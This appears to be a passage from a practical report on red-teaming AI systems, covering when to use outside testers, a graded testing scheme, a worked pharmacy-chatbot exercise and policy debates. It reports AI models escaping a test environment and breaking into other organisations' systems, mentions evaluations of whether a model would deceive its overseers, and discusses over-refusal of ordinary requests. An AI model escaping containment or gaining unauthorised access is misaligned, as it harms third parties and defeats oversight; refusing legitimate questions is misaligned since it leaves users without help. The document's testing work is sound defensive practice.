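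Anthropic's engineers had missed the flaws despite knowing the infrastructure. But METR said the misclassification flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of that infrastructure, so a tester without internal access would probably have missed it too. The successful method combined an outside perspective with internal access. The exercise was small and doesn't show whether an Anthropic employee with three free weeks would have done as well.

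External testers' other advantage is that they have less to lose from bad results. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argue that testers of general-purpose models have so much discretion over their methods that they can bias the outcome. Without falsifying anything, a team under pressure to launch can choose milder attacks, stop a day early or classify an awkward result as out of scope.

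External testers can also have conflicts of interest. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluation groups too close to the top AI companies. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, but a former Anthropic employee recently moved there. One of the lead outside investigators of an OpenAI security incident is married to someone who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, although according to METR the appointment came after the investigation had ended. Because the field is so small, a buyer should ask about testers' previous jobs, personal ties and hopes of future work, as well as who pays them.

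### Where outside testing adds most

According to *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, external assessors can confirm the developer's own tests, examine its safety claims with different methods, or add expertise and staff. The report describes external assessment as particularly valuable when a model is approaching or has reached a capability threshold, or when the developer is introducing a new kind of safeguard. For a model far from any threshold, a limited check of the developer's work may be enough.

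When a model scores near a threshold, a small error can change the decision. Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards once a model solves half of a set of dangerous tasks, and the model solves 47% in the developer's own test. A faulty grader or a poorly worded instruction could explain the three-point gap. The Forum notes that outsiders who repeat a test often find this kind of problem, including mistakes in the original software and scores that change with minor rewording.

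A new safeguard has no history of surviving attacks, and its designers are likely to test for the attacks they had in mind when they built it. The Forum observes that protections which block direct requests may fail against indirect ones, and that safety training often changes a model only superficially, leaving harmful capabilities accessible.

The Forum's members have a stake in this question because they would host the outside evaluators and often pay for them. Its support for outside testing near thresholds is more convincing as a result, since developers have little reason to exaggerate the need, but its view of when limited checks suffice deserves more suspicion. The report lets the developer decide the timing and depth of outside work, and the developer's own tests also determine how close a model seems to a threshold. If those tests underestimate the model's capabilities, the developer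 won't bring in outside testers. Occasional outside checks of models that appear safe would reduce this problem.

Most deployers have no capability thresholds, but they can apply the same reasoning to their own risk ratings. A system on the border between medium and high risk warrants an outside opinion, and so does one whose safety depends on a filter that nobody has used before.

### A graded scheme

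No single standard prescribes who should test which system, so the five grades below combine the three risk levels with the Forum's triggers, the EU code's example of 20 business days, and a set of testing tiers from the UK government.

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes tiered testing, in which a worrying result at one level triggers the next. Light automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Standard tests add manual work and take one to two weeks. The most intensive tests, with full expert red teaming, can take several weeks. The effort figures in the table are rules of thumb based on these durations, and a complex system may need much more time.

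| Grade | Trigger | Effort | What moves a system up | What moves it down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developer tests only | Low risk even if the safeguards fail | One to three days, then automated tests after each update | Sensitive data, a tool that can act, or public users | Already the minimum |
| 2. Separate internal team | Medium risk of a familiar kind that staff can judge | One to two weeks | A finding that nobody in-house can assess, or a new kind of safeguard | Removing the tool or data that created the risk |
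| 3. Added outside experts | Medium risk that calls for missing expertise or depends on a new safeguard | Two to four weeks, with two to five experts | A credible route to death, permanent injury or irreversible harm to many | Hiring the missing expertise, once the safeguard has a record in use |
| 4. Independent evaluation before release | High risk, or a result close to a capability threshold | At least 20 business days, with methods the evaluator chooses | A danger that testers cannot judge without secret information | A redesign that removes the severe scenario, confirmed by the evaluator |
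| 5. Government testers | High risk that requires classified knowledge to assess | Several weeks, alongside the independent evaluation | Already the maximum, so unresolved doubts should delay release | A finding by those testers that classified knowledge makes no difference |

Each grade adds to the ones before it, so a frontier developer with government testers still needs engineers who attack the system every day. At grade 3, the company can direct the experts' work, which is fine when it mainly lacks their knowledge. At grade 4, the company also needs a check on its own judgement, so the evaluator must be free to choose the attacks and state its conclusions.

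One trigger is enough to move a system up, but moving it down should require a written reason from somebody outside the product team. A tight budget is not a valid reason, and a test that found nothing is a weak one, especially if the test was short.

If a company can't find a suitable evaluator in time, it can postpone the release, start with a small group of users or remove the most dangerous tool. It should not quietly treat a grade 4 system as grade 3.

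Even the largest companies have given external testers little time. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that the longest continuous access any external evaluator had to OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release was more than two weeks but no more than three. That is less than the 20 business days at grade 4, even though GPT-5 has far more users than most companies will ever have.

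### Three systems

An engineering company builds an assistant that searches its technical manuals and safety procedures for staff. Every employee is already allowed to read all the documents, and the assistant can't change files or send messages. The main danger is a wrong answer, which staff can check against the linked page. If following a garbled procedure couldn't seriously injure anyone, the system is low-risk and belongs at grade 1. One of the assistant's developers can spend two days asking it misleading questions and checking how it answers when two manuals conflict.

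If the company adds personnel files to the search, a fault in the access controls could show a junior employee somebody else's disciplinary record. Testing for this should be done by a separate internal team, which moves the assistant to grade 2. The team should log in as different kinds of employee and try to reach documents those employees are not allowed to see. If customers could also upload documents, the company would need outside help unless its own team had experience with prompt injection.

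A pharmacy's public medicines chatbot needs far more testing, even though it may use a weaker model. Customers ask it about doses, side effects and whether they can combine two medicines. A wrong answer could kill someone, so the chatbot is high-risk and belongs at grade 4. Many failures would involve no attacker. For example, a parent might give a child's weight in pounds and the chatbot might treat the number as kilograms.

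The pharmacy can use its own staff to test the ordinary questions. It should then bring in practising pharmacists, a poisons specialist and people who work with customers who have limited English. For the independent evaluation, a university pharmacy department could write its own questions and report to the company's senior pharmacist instead of the product manager.

A narrower product would need less testing. Suppose the chatbot could only display approved text about opening hours and stock, and passed every medical question to a human pharmacist. It could no longer invent a fatal dose, but it might still fail to pass on an urgent question, and the handover would be a new safeguard. Grade 3 would therefore suit the first release. The redesign might also cost less than the evaluation it would make unnecessary.

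The last example, a frontier agent that can find and exploit weaknesses in well-defended computer networks, belongs at grade 5. Independent evaluators can measure how well it attacks a simulated network, but they may not know which weaknesses in real infrastructure hostile states are already exploiting. UK AISI argues that state-backed evaluators can use this kind of national security information in their tests. It also says that evaluation science is too young for any tester to certify a system as safe, so the developer remains responsible for the release decision even after a government test.

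Limiting the agent to approved customers would reduce the number of possible attackers, but the company's own use would remain dangerous. In July 2026, during internal testing, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic later disclosed three incidents in which its internal models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Independent testing of an agent like this should begin before wide use inside the company, because an evaluation timed for the public release could come too late.

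### Working out whether outside testing pays

An estimate of costs and benefits can help when the grade is uncertain. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a system has a serious flaw, a 40% chance that the internal team misses it, and a 50% chance that outsiders then find it. The chance that outside testing catches a flaw the company would otherwise have missed is:

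0.30 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.06, or 6%

A $60,000 outside test pays for itself if the avoided loss exceeds $60,000 ÷ 0.06, or $1 million, assuming the company fixes whatever the test finds.

The 50% is probably the least reliable estimate here. Outside testers will tend to miss the same flaws as the internal team if they have read the same research, use the same public tools and accept the client's description of the system. If these shared blind spots cut their chance of finding a missed flaw to 20%, outside testing catches one only 2.4% of the time, and the avoided loss must exceed $2.5 million to justify the testing.

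| Assumptions | Chance of catching a missed flaw | Avoided loss at which a $60,000 test breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 6% | $1 million |
| Outsiders share the insiders' blind spots and find 20% | 2.4% | $2.5 million |
| A better internal team misses only 10% | 1.5% | $4 million |
| A new type of system has a 60% chance of a serious flaw | 12% | $500,000 |

The calculation can change which team a company hires. If the $60,000 team thinks much like the company's own staff, it might have a 20% chance of finding a missed flaw, while a team with a different background might charge $120,000 and have a 50% chance. The more expensive team would then be the better deal, because it would break even at $2 million, compared with $2.5 million for the cheaper one.

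"Avoided loss" means the loss the company would expect from leaving the flaw in place, minus the cost of the repair. If the flaw had a one-in-five chance of causing an incident and the repair cost nothing, the incident would have to cost more than $5 million under the starting figures. An incident involving the engineering company's manual search will not cost nearly that much, but one involving a pharmacy chatbot with thousands of daily users might.

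Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, but a company can improve its estimates by recording how many flaws each outside test found that its own team had missed. It can also plant known flaws in a copy of the system and count how many its internal testers find, though planted flaws may be easier to spot than real ones. For catastrophic risks, these estimates are too uncertain to justify skipping a test, and the graded scheme is a better guide.

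### Why companies buy too little testing

The calculation assumes that the buyer bears the whole loss, but others often bear some or all of it. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the customer is injured and may never learn that the advice was wrong, or may be unable to prove it. When an agent breaks into another company's network, that company has to clean up. Bankruptcy also limits what a small company can lose, however much harm it causes.

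Under the starting figures, the $60,000 test is worth buying for society as a whole once the total avoided loss exceeds $1 million. A company that would bear only a quarter of the loss benefits from buying the test only if that total exceeds $4 million. Between those two figures, a company that cares only about its own costs will skip a test that is worth its cost to society. With shared blind spots, the company's threshold rises to $10 million.

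Companies do bear some of the cost of incidents. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had temporarily slowed model development and suffered "great cost and delays to frontier research". Charnock and colleagues therefore argue that finding weaknesses early can save developers money. That gives a developer a reason to test, but only while testing saves it at least as much money as it costs.

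A test of a widely used model also helps every business that builds on it, and the developer cannot easily charge them all for the benefit. Each business could commission its own test, but together they would pay many times for much of the same information, usually with less access to the model. Liability, insurance and contracts can shift more of the loss or the testing cost onto the developer. A rule can also require outside testing directly.

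### Should outside testing be the default?

In March 2025, while the EU was finalising its code of practice, Soder and Oueslati proposed outside assessment by default for the most powerful general-purpose models before release. Their position statement for interface, a European think tank, allowed an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor.

They support the proposal by citing Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as scandals in which the pursuit of profit compromised safety or honesty. But Enron's and Wirecard's outside auditors, Arthur Andersen and EY, approved misleading accounts for years. These two cases support requiring assessors to be independent at least as strongly as requiring them to be external.

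Supporters of external testing also argue that powerful AI models should face outside checks because EU law requires them for syringes and boilers. The comparison is somewhat persuasive, although the AI Act lets most providers of listed high-risk systems check their own compliance.

Soder and Oueslati's most persuasive argument is that start-ups have little bargaining power with large AI developers. A carmaker can demand certificates from its suppliers, but a start-up usually has to accept a large developer's terms or go without the model. If nobody independent has tested the model, the start-up must either pay for tests it can't afford or trust the seller. They add that the cost of independent testing is minimal for developers that spend millions or even billions on training. It would not be minimal for a small company with a low-risk assistant, but their proposal would not apply to such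 a company.

The German parliament's lobby register contains a detailed industry objection, the two-page submission *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*. The submission names no author, but Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025) records that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent it to the economics ministry on 10 February 2025.

Microsoft objected to a requirement in a draft code to give outside evaluators, on request, "non-restrictive" access and enough time, engineering support and computing power. It said this went far beyond the usual practice of admitting selected assessors under strict security and confidentiality rules. It wanted the code to recognise alternatives after release, such as independent research, bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws) and responsible disclosure.

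Those methods are useful because a public product attracts a wider range of attackers than any test team can imitate. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that people may discover the most dangerous attacks only after release. But a bug bounty that starts on launch day cannot prevent harm that day, and some harms are irreversible, so a bounty works better alongside testing before release than in place of it.

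The security objection is more serious because an evaluator with deep access could leak trade secrets or dangerous information. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators only the access they need, logging what they do and checking what they take away. They also recommend a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. In the United States, some senior bank examiners face a one-year restriction on working for banks they have supervised. With strong enough rules, an evaluator could pose less risk to trade secrets than an employee who is free to move straight to a rival.

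The German digital industry association Bitkom (2025) raised the issue of bureaucracy when the final code appeared in July 2025. It welcomed the prospect of legal certainty but criticised the testing duties as extensive and vague. Microsoft's German subsidiary is a member of Bitkom, so the two objections are not entirely independent. Vague duties are still a problem, because a company can't budget for a test if it doesn't know how much testing is enough. A minimum duration and a named standard of independence would address much of that complaint.

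The shortage of evaluators is the hardest objection to answer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that the capacity for rigorous external evaluation remains concentrated in a handful of well-resourced organisations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicts that a proposed oversight body's scarcest resource will be people who can test frontier capabilities properly. A law that suddenly required external testing could overload the good evaluators or create a market for weak ones that approve anything. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

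Soder and Oueslati reply that guaranteed demand would encourage new evaluators to enter the market, helped by public funding and an accreditation scheme. That is plausible, but specialists take years to train. The exemption Soder and Oueslati propose would keep the shortage from blocking every release in the meantime. The final EU code adopted a similar compromise.

Voluntary testing can put more open developers at a disadvantage. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer that invites evaluators in may expose embarrassing or legally damaging facts, while a competitor that refuses them avoids that risk. A common testing requirement would remove this disadvantage among the companies it covers.

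The United States is moving towards outside scrutiny without a general federal requirement. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI confirmed it was working with Anthropic and Google on such a body. It would be modelled on the financial industry's self-regulator for brokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) says the body would test advanced models before deployment. Curi reports that the White House also prefers the industry to regulate itself. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law.

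On balance, external testing should be the default for frontier models and other high-risk systems, with a narrow exemption when no qualified evaluator is available. The objections about security and vague duties are mostly about how to write the rule. The shortage of evaluators is a good reason not to extend the rule to every chatbot, because a specialist who spends a month testing a staff search tool can't spend that time on a system that could kill someone.

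## Running an internal red team

The pharmacy's medicines chatbot needs an independent evaluation before release because a wrong dose could kill someone. The pharmacy's own red team should test it first, so that the outside evaluators don't spend time on faults that staff could have found. The pharmacy's figures below are illustrative.

Much of the practical advice comes from Microsoft, which has had an AI red team since 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team learned from more than 80 operations.

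### Setting the scope

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the harm a system could do and working backwards to the ways that harm could happen. They find this produces more useful results than starting with a list of attack techniques. Knowing what the system can do helps narrow the search. For example, a small model that can't read encoded text doesn't need tests with encoded instructions.

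The pharmacy's team lists four harms: a dangerous dose, a missed interaction between two medicines, a failure to recognise an emergency, and the exposure of another customer's conversation. The scope therefore includes the model, the medicines database, the filters, the website, the stored conversations and the handover to a human pharmacist.

One of Microsoft's cases shows why the scope should cover the whole system. An AI application that processed video relied on an outdated piece of ordinary software, which could have let a malicious file reach internal resources. The product team updated the component and isolated it from the network.

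The Microsoft team also found that simple, hand-written attacks often work as well as mathematically optimised ones, which usually require full access to the model. A pharmacy can therefore learn a lot without hiring machine-learning researchers.

### Describing attackers and ordinary users

Microsoft's team describes each failure in five parts: the system, the actor, the method, the weakness and the impact. The actor can be an attacker or somebody who means no harm. Two of the pharmacy's scenarios look like this:

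| Part | Parent of a sick child | Customer seeking an unsafe amount |
|---|---|---|
| System | Chatbot and medicines database | Chatbot, filters and handover to a pharmacist |
| Actor | Worried, with no harmful intent | Determined to get the chatbot's approval |
| Method | Gives the child's weight in pounds | Claims to be a nurse and spreads the request over several messages |
| Weakness | Chatbot assumes kilograms | Chatbot trusts the claim and judges each message separately |
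| Impact | A dose about 2.2 times too high | An overdose |

For deliberate misuse, the Frontier Model Forum advises companies to describe the stages of the attack and estimate its impact. Describing the stages helps testers find where the AI's assistance would make the most difference.

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that the same harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker elicits it, though most safety research assumes an attacker. That is certainly true for the pharmacy, where worried parents will far outnumber attackers and have less reason to distrust the answer.

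Besides attackers and ordinary customers, some users are in distress. In another Microsoft case, testers played such users in long conversations with a chatbot, including someone grieving and someone who spoke of self-harm. The team was working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that give examples of acceptable and risky responses. The pharmacy needs similar examples, because a question about the largest safe dose could come from a cautious patient or from someone in danger.

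### Defining a violation

Testers should agree on what counts as a failure before they see any answers. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) explains how the data company Scale AI does this. Scale sells red-teaming to AI developers, businesses and governments, so it has an interest in promoting the method, but any internal team can copy the method.

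Scale's graders first score the request without reading the response, because a more dangerous response can make the same request look more malicious. They then score how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, based on how much work remains. Someone given only an explanation of an attack must still write the code and choose a target, while someone given working code only has to choose a target.

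The two scores together determine whether a finding is critical, high or medium. If a model supplies a working scanning tool, the finding is medium when the user asked to check their own code and critical when the user named a target. Graders score the conversation as a whole, so an attacker gains nothing by splitting a request into innocent-looking pieces. They also ignore cover stories and judge what the user asked for.

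In September 2026, Scale tested six models on 1,849 human-written cyber misuse prompts. An AI judge counted a response as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst model, whose open weights anyone can download and run, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%.

These rates do not measure usefulness, since a model that refused every request would score a perfect 0%. Each prompt was a single message, so the test did not cover requests split over several turns. It also did not measure what a model could do as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, although Oathout and colleagues themselves recommend testing models that way.

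Scale counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure too. Its testers write about one topic in four ways and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. Such comparisons can expose crude safeguards. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three frontier models that refused one request but complied with another for the same actions, purely because the opening words differed.

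Others have started measuring both kinds of failure. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that rates models on refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Scale Labs studied wrongful refusals using 2,390 real interactions from a student cyber-defence competition, whose participants were authorised to do what they asked about. Real requests are a good choice because testers who invent harmless questions may make them too obviously harmless.

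Developers sometimes accept wrongful refusals deliberately. Anthropic set the filters on Claude Fable 5 to block more borderline cybersecurity requests than those on earlier models, knowing that this would also stop some legitimate work. A pharmacy has less room for that trade, because a parent who gets no answer about a dose may guess. Its team adapts Scale's two scores as follows:

| What the customer asks | Chatbot refuses and offers no other help | Chatbot is vague or omits a warning | Chatbot gives specific, harmful advice |
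|---|---|---|---|
| How to store a medicine | Low | Low | Medium |
| What dose to take, or whether two medicines mix | Medium | High | Critical |
| What to do about signs of an emergency | Critical | High | Critical |
| How to misuse a medicine | Pass | Medium | Critical |

### Choosing and briefing the testers

The pharmacy appoints five testers: a leader from the risk department, a security engineer, two branch pharmacists, and a customer adviser who speaks Polish. None of them built the chatbot. They have ten working days for testing and two more for a retest after the developers make fixes.

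Specialists are essential because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AI judges are less reliable in fields such as medicine than at simple tasks like spotting hate speech. Languages also need separate attention. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, refusals learned from English-only safety training carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. But the team said that less widely used languages needed more investigation, and that testers have to consider what counts as harmful in different cultures.

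Pharmacists and customer advisers may not know how to attack an AI system. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) suggests that inventing a persona, a fictional person with a particular background, may be an easier way to start than learning technical categories of attack. For example, a customer adviser could play an elderly man who knows his tablets only by their colour.

The wording of the testers' instructions can change what they find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, then ran 22,500 simulated attacks on five models. They kept the attacking model and its method the same and varied only the instructions. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about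 1.24, almost as much as changing the model under attack (about 1.31).

Instructions that explicitly defined the harm had a lower success rate than those that didn't, 15.1% compared with 18.7%. This is a weak reason to withhold definitions from human testers, because the definitions came from particular organisations' instructions, which also differed in other ways, and the attacker was an AI model that a formal description of harm might have made more cautious.

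The pharmacy's team can avoid the problem by giving testers a broad goal and three examples for the first two days, then the full table. It should keep the instructions with the results, because finding few problems in an area may only mean that nobody told the testers to look there.

### Testing by hand, then with software

The team spends one day planning and five days testing by hand. Each tester holds about 16 conversations a day, making 400 in total. For each failure, the tester saves the full conversation, the version of the system and the reason for the severity score.

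| Area | Conversations by hand | Distinct problems found, including by software |
|---|---|---|
| Doses by age and weight | 120 | 7 |
| Combinations of medicines | 90 | 5 |
| Emergencies and distress | 60 | 4 |
| Ordinary questions that deserve an answer | 80 | 4 |
| Data leaks and software flaws | 50 | 4 |

Manual testing comes first because it finds attacks worth automating. Microsoft's team built PyRIT, a free toolkit that generates prompts, runs automated attacks and scores responses. It lets testers test more cases and repeat each one. Repetition matters because a model may answer the same question safely nine times and dangerously the tenth.

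The pharmacy picks 150 of its conversations, has software reword each in ten ways, and runs every version four times. That produces 6,000 tests in two days. An AI grader flags 420 as failures, and the pharmacists agree with 240 of those. They also read a random 200 of the 5,580 that the grader passed and find three failures. If the same 1.5% rate held for all 5,580, the grader would have missed about 84 failures, but an estimate based on three cases is very rough.

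Automation has become much faster. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), a paper by one tool's developers, reports that the tool ran 674 attacks in 7,727 trials against Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours, without anyone writing code. About 85% of the attacks succeeded, and the tool classified 232 findings as critical. Someone still has to check whether those findings are in fact critical, which could easily take longer than the attacks did. A pharmacist who spent ten minutes on each would need almost 39 hours.

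### Scoring, fixing and retesting

The team spends its last two days grouping failures that have the same cause and agreeing on their severity. Published severity scales can help, but many are for particular dangers. Microsoft rates flaws in its AI systems by type and by the sensitivity of the data involved, so it rates the theft of a confidential model as critical. Anthropic has drafted a scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks, based on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they could turn it into a working attack, and how easily they could discover it.

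Neither scale would help much with a wrong dose, but the pharmacy adopts one of Anthropic's rules that would. Reviewers can raise a finding's severity above the calculated level but never lower it, so a product manager can't argue a critical finding down to medium just before launch.

The pharmacy also decides in advance which findings will block release. An open critical finding always blocks it, and an open high-severity finding does unless the senior pharmacist signs an exception with an expiry date. To be released, the chatbot must refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of 300 ordinary questions.

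Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and product teams fix them. The pharmacy divides the work the same way, and its developers take eight days to make their changes. The red team then repeats each failed conversation 20 times, with new wording, and runs the 300 ordinary questions again.

| Severity | Open after the first test | Open after the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | 1 |
| High | 6 | 2, including 1 new |
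| Medium | 9 | 4 |
| Low | 6 | 5 |

The remaining critical problem is the confusion between pounds and kilograms. The developers had instructed the chatbot to ask which unit a parent meant, and it now does so in English but often fails to in Polish. The new problem is a side effect of the repairs. The chatbot has become so cautious that it refuses 45 of the 300 ordinary questions (15%), up from 12 before. A single refusal would usually be rated medium, but the team raises the problem to high because it affects so many customers.

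The release therefore does not go ahead. The developers replace the instruction about units with an ordinary web form that rejects any weight entered without a unit, and they loosen the filter. In a second retest, the team finds no open problems rated critical or high, and the chatbot refuses 14 of the ordinary questions, just under 5%. The chatbot can now go to the independent evaluators, who should test the repaired areas again because twenty clean repetitions can't prove that a rare failure has gone.

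Each finding then becomes a permanent test that includes the original conversation, several rewordings and a few similar questions that the chatbot *should* answer. Software runs these tests after every update, and a pharmacist reads any new failures. The red team keeps some of the rewordings secret so that the developers can't tune the chatbot to pass them. The pharmacy should ask its lawyers early how to store the findings, since legal privilege may protect some of them.

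Bullwinkel and colleagues used repeated rounds of attack and repair on Microsoft's Phi-3 models. A more realistic goal than complete security, which they don't expect any number of rounds to achieve, is to make a successful attack cost more than it is worth. Accidental harm involves no attacker to deter, so the pharmacy has to keep looking for these failures after release.

### When the organisation gets in the way

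A good procedure can still fail if managers don't want to hear the results. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work, including in-house testers, contractors, product managers and university researchers. They coded the transcripts by topic and looked for recurring themes.

Eleven participants described red-teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described it starting just before release. Fixing a serious problem at that stage is expensive and delays the launch. One contractor's team found it could interrupt the sensors feeding an AI weather system. Furious managers ordered the team to stop its attacks because they wanted the defenders to win.

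Other exercises amounted to working through a checklist. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make the chatbot produce them. At a social media company, four testers divided up a keyword list and discussed little else. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the *second*-least compliant in the industry, since regulators would go after the worst.

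The red teams were often weak as well as late. One project had six junior testers facing 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

The sample is too small to show how common these problems are. The researchers found participants through social networks and referrals, and more than half of them had been red-teaming for less than a year. The lists of sensitive terms also reflect Chinese rules on content. But the pressure to launch is not unique to China. *PersonaTeaming* also describes industry red-teaming as competing for time within product release cycles.

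An obvious remedy is to involve the red team earlier, as Ren and colleagues recommend. Majumdar and colleagues propose red-teaming the entire development process in seven stages. At the pharmacy, the team might ask these questions:

| Stage | Question for the pharmacy |
|---|---|
| Inception | Would a searchable leaflet do the job more safely? |
| Design | What happens when the chatbot is unsure and no pharmacist is available? |
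| Data | Does the medicines database include brand names and children's doses? |
| Development | Who can change the chatbot's instructions or add outside software? |
| Deployment | Can staff restore the old version if an update fails? |
| Maintenance | Are answers getting worse as medical guidance changes? |
| Retirement | Who deletes the stored conversations, and where will customers go for advice? |

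The proposal draws on experience in computer security and has not yet been shown to work in a trial. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that coordinating so much work across an organisation would be difficult. But choosing the web form at the design stage would have taken an afternoon and spared the pharmacy a failed retest.

Early involvement carries a risk. One researcher whom Ren and colleagues interviewed warned that testers who know how developers trained a model tend to follow predictable lines of attack. The pharmacy can reduce this risk by keeping at least one tester out of the design meetings.

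The red team also needs a manager outside the product team, as the US Navy's submarine red team had. At the pharmacy, the red team's leader reports to the senior pharmacist, who also controls the team's budget and decides whether its members get promoted. The senior pharmacist also needs the authority to delay release, because the reporting line is of little use if the product manager can launch anyway.

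Because the release rule is written down, the red team can't invent a new reason for delay at the last minute. This limits the danger that a team with this backing will block everything, which product managers may worry about. The chief executive could still overrule the senior pharmacist, but should have to do so in writing and name the open findings.

### Protecting the testers

Red-teaming can distress testers even when they know the conversations are fictional. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, distinguish it from content moderation because testers help create the disturbing material as well as read it. To get a realistic result, they may have to think and write like an abuser or a violent extremist.

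Pendse and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave simulated electric shocks to a virtual learner. The participants knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress. The effect was weaker when they communicated with her only by text, but it didn't disappear.

There is less direct evidence about red-teamers. Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, surveyed 67 people who moderate, label or test content, but only nine of them did any red-teaming. The researchers also interviewed 22 workers and held workshops with 14. According to Pendse and colleagues, the study found that the better people were at red-teaming, the worse they felt about themselves. Managers could make this worse by rewarding testers for the number of shocking outputs they produce.

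Most companies in the Ren study offered no formal psychological support. One participant said that managers gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women because they considered women more "stable" and less likely to quit.

Many of the basic precautions cost little. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) lists content warnings, breaks, mood monitoring, the right to opt out and a choice of topics. In their 2022 exercise, Ganguli and colleagues also suggested that workers switch to less harmful tasks. They paid workers for their time instead of setting quotas, and gave one group a shared chat channel for support. Pendse and colleagues add practices from other professions, such as varied assignments and the debriefings that help actors separate themselves from a role. These seem sensible, though nobody has shown how well they work for red-teamers.

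Automation reduces how much disturbing material testers have to write, but people still need to check the results. Feffer and colleagues used AI models for both the attacks and the grading, but still had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the output.

At the pharmacy, the hardest role to play is a suicidal customer. Testers volunteer for it, work in pairs for no more than two hours a day and can stop without giving a reason. Each session ends with a paid half-hour debriefing, and a counsellor from outside the company is available throughout the exercise and for a month afterwards.

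## Running an external red team

The pharmacy's medicines chatbot has passed its internal tests, so the university pharmacy department can begin the independent evaluation. Before testing starts, the two sides must agree on the question the evaluation will answer, the testers, the system version, the depth of access, the time allowed, the payment, the confidentiality rules, the right to publish and how to report urgent findings. They should settle the question first because it determines who is qualified to answer it, what they need to see and how long they will take. The pharmacy's details are again illustrative.

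### The question

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides outside assessment into independent evaluation, methodology review and expert probing. Independent evaluators examined how long GPT-5 could work unaided, whether it would deceive its overseers and how well it could plan laboratory work, among other things.

In a methodology review, outsiders examine the developer's tests instead of running their own. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained it to test whether a malicious user could make it reach the company's High threshold for biological or cyber capability. The experiment was expensive, and few outside organisations could have repeated it. Over several weeks, outside assessors studied the methods and results and recommended changes. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and explained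 why it rejected the rest.

In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and answer survey questions about its performance. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a version that would answer any request, and they worked through biological scenarios of their own. They scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI treats expert probing as separate from red teaming, a term it uses more narrowly than usual to mean attacking particular safeguards.

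A methodology review can expose a faulty experiment but is unlikely to reveal a danger that the developer never tested for. Expert probing yields informed opinions, but experts may overestimate how well a novice would do with the model's help, because they fill gaps in the instructions it gives without noticing. The pharmacy's chatbot is a high-risk system, so it needs an independent evaluation. The pharmacy also adds a one-day methodology review of its AI grader, which missed some failures in the internal tests.

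Ahmad and colleagues suggest starting each area of testing with a hypothesis about "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what". The pharmacy asks whether a customer who means no harm could get advice that would cause serious injury, and under what conditions. It also gives the evaluators three days to explore freely, since they can miss unexpected problems when they focus on a precise question.

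### The testers

The pharmacy is asking about ordinary customers, so the evaluators must understand how those customers talk about medicines. Ahmad and colleagues advise considering testers' age, education, location and languages as well as their profession. The university department recruits two practising pharmacists, a poisons specialist and an adviser who works with recent immigrants. The pharmacy can object to a conflict of interest but can't choose the testers.

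A large company can keep a standing pool of outside testers. In July 2026, Microsoft described its External Red Team Alliance, which works with universities, researchers and regional experts (Siva Kumar, 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*). Regional partners could help with less widely used languages that Microsoft's own red team had said needed more investigation. A standing pool saves recruitment time, but its members may come to share the company's assumptions, so it makes sense to bring in newcomers regularly.

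### The version of the system

The most useful version to test depends on which decision the results are meant to inform. This table is adapted from the trade-offs Ahmad and colleagues describe.

| Version | What testers can learn | Main drawback |
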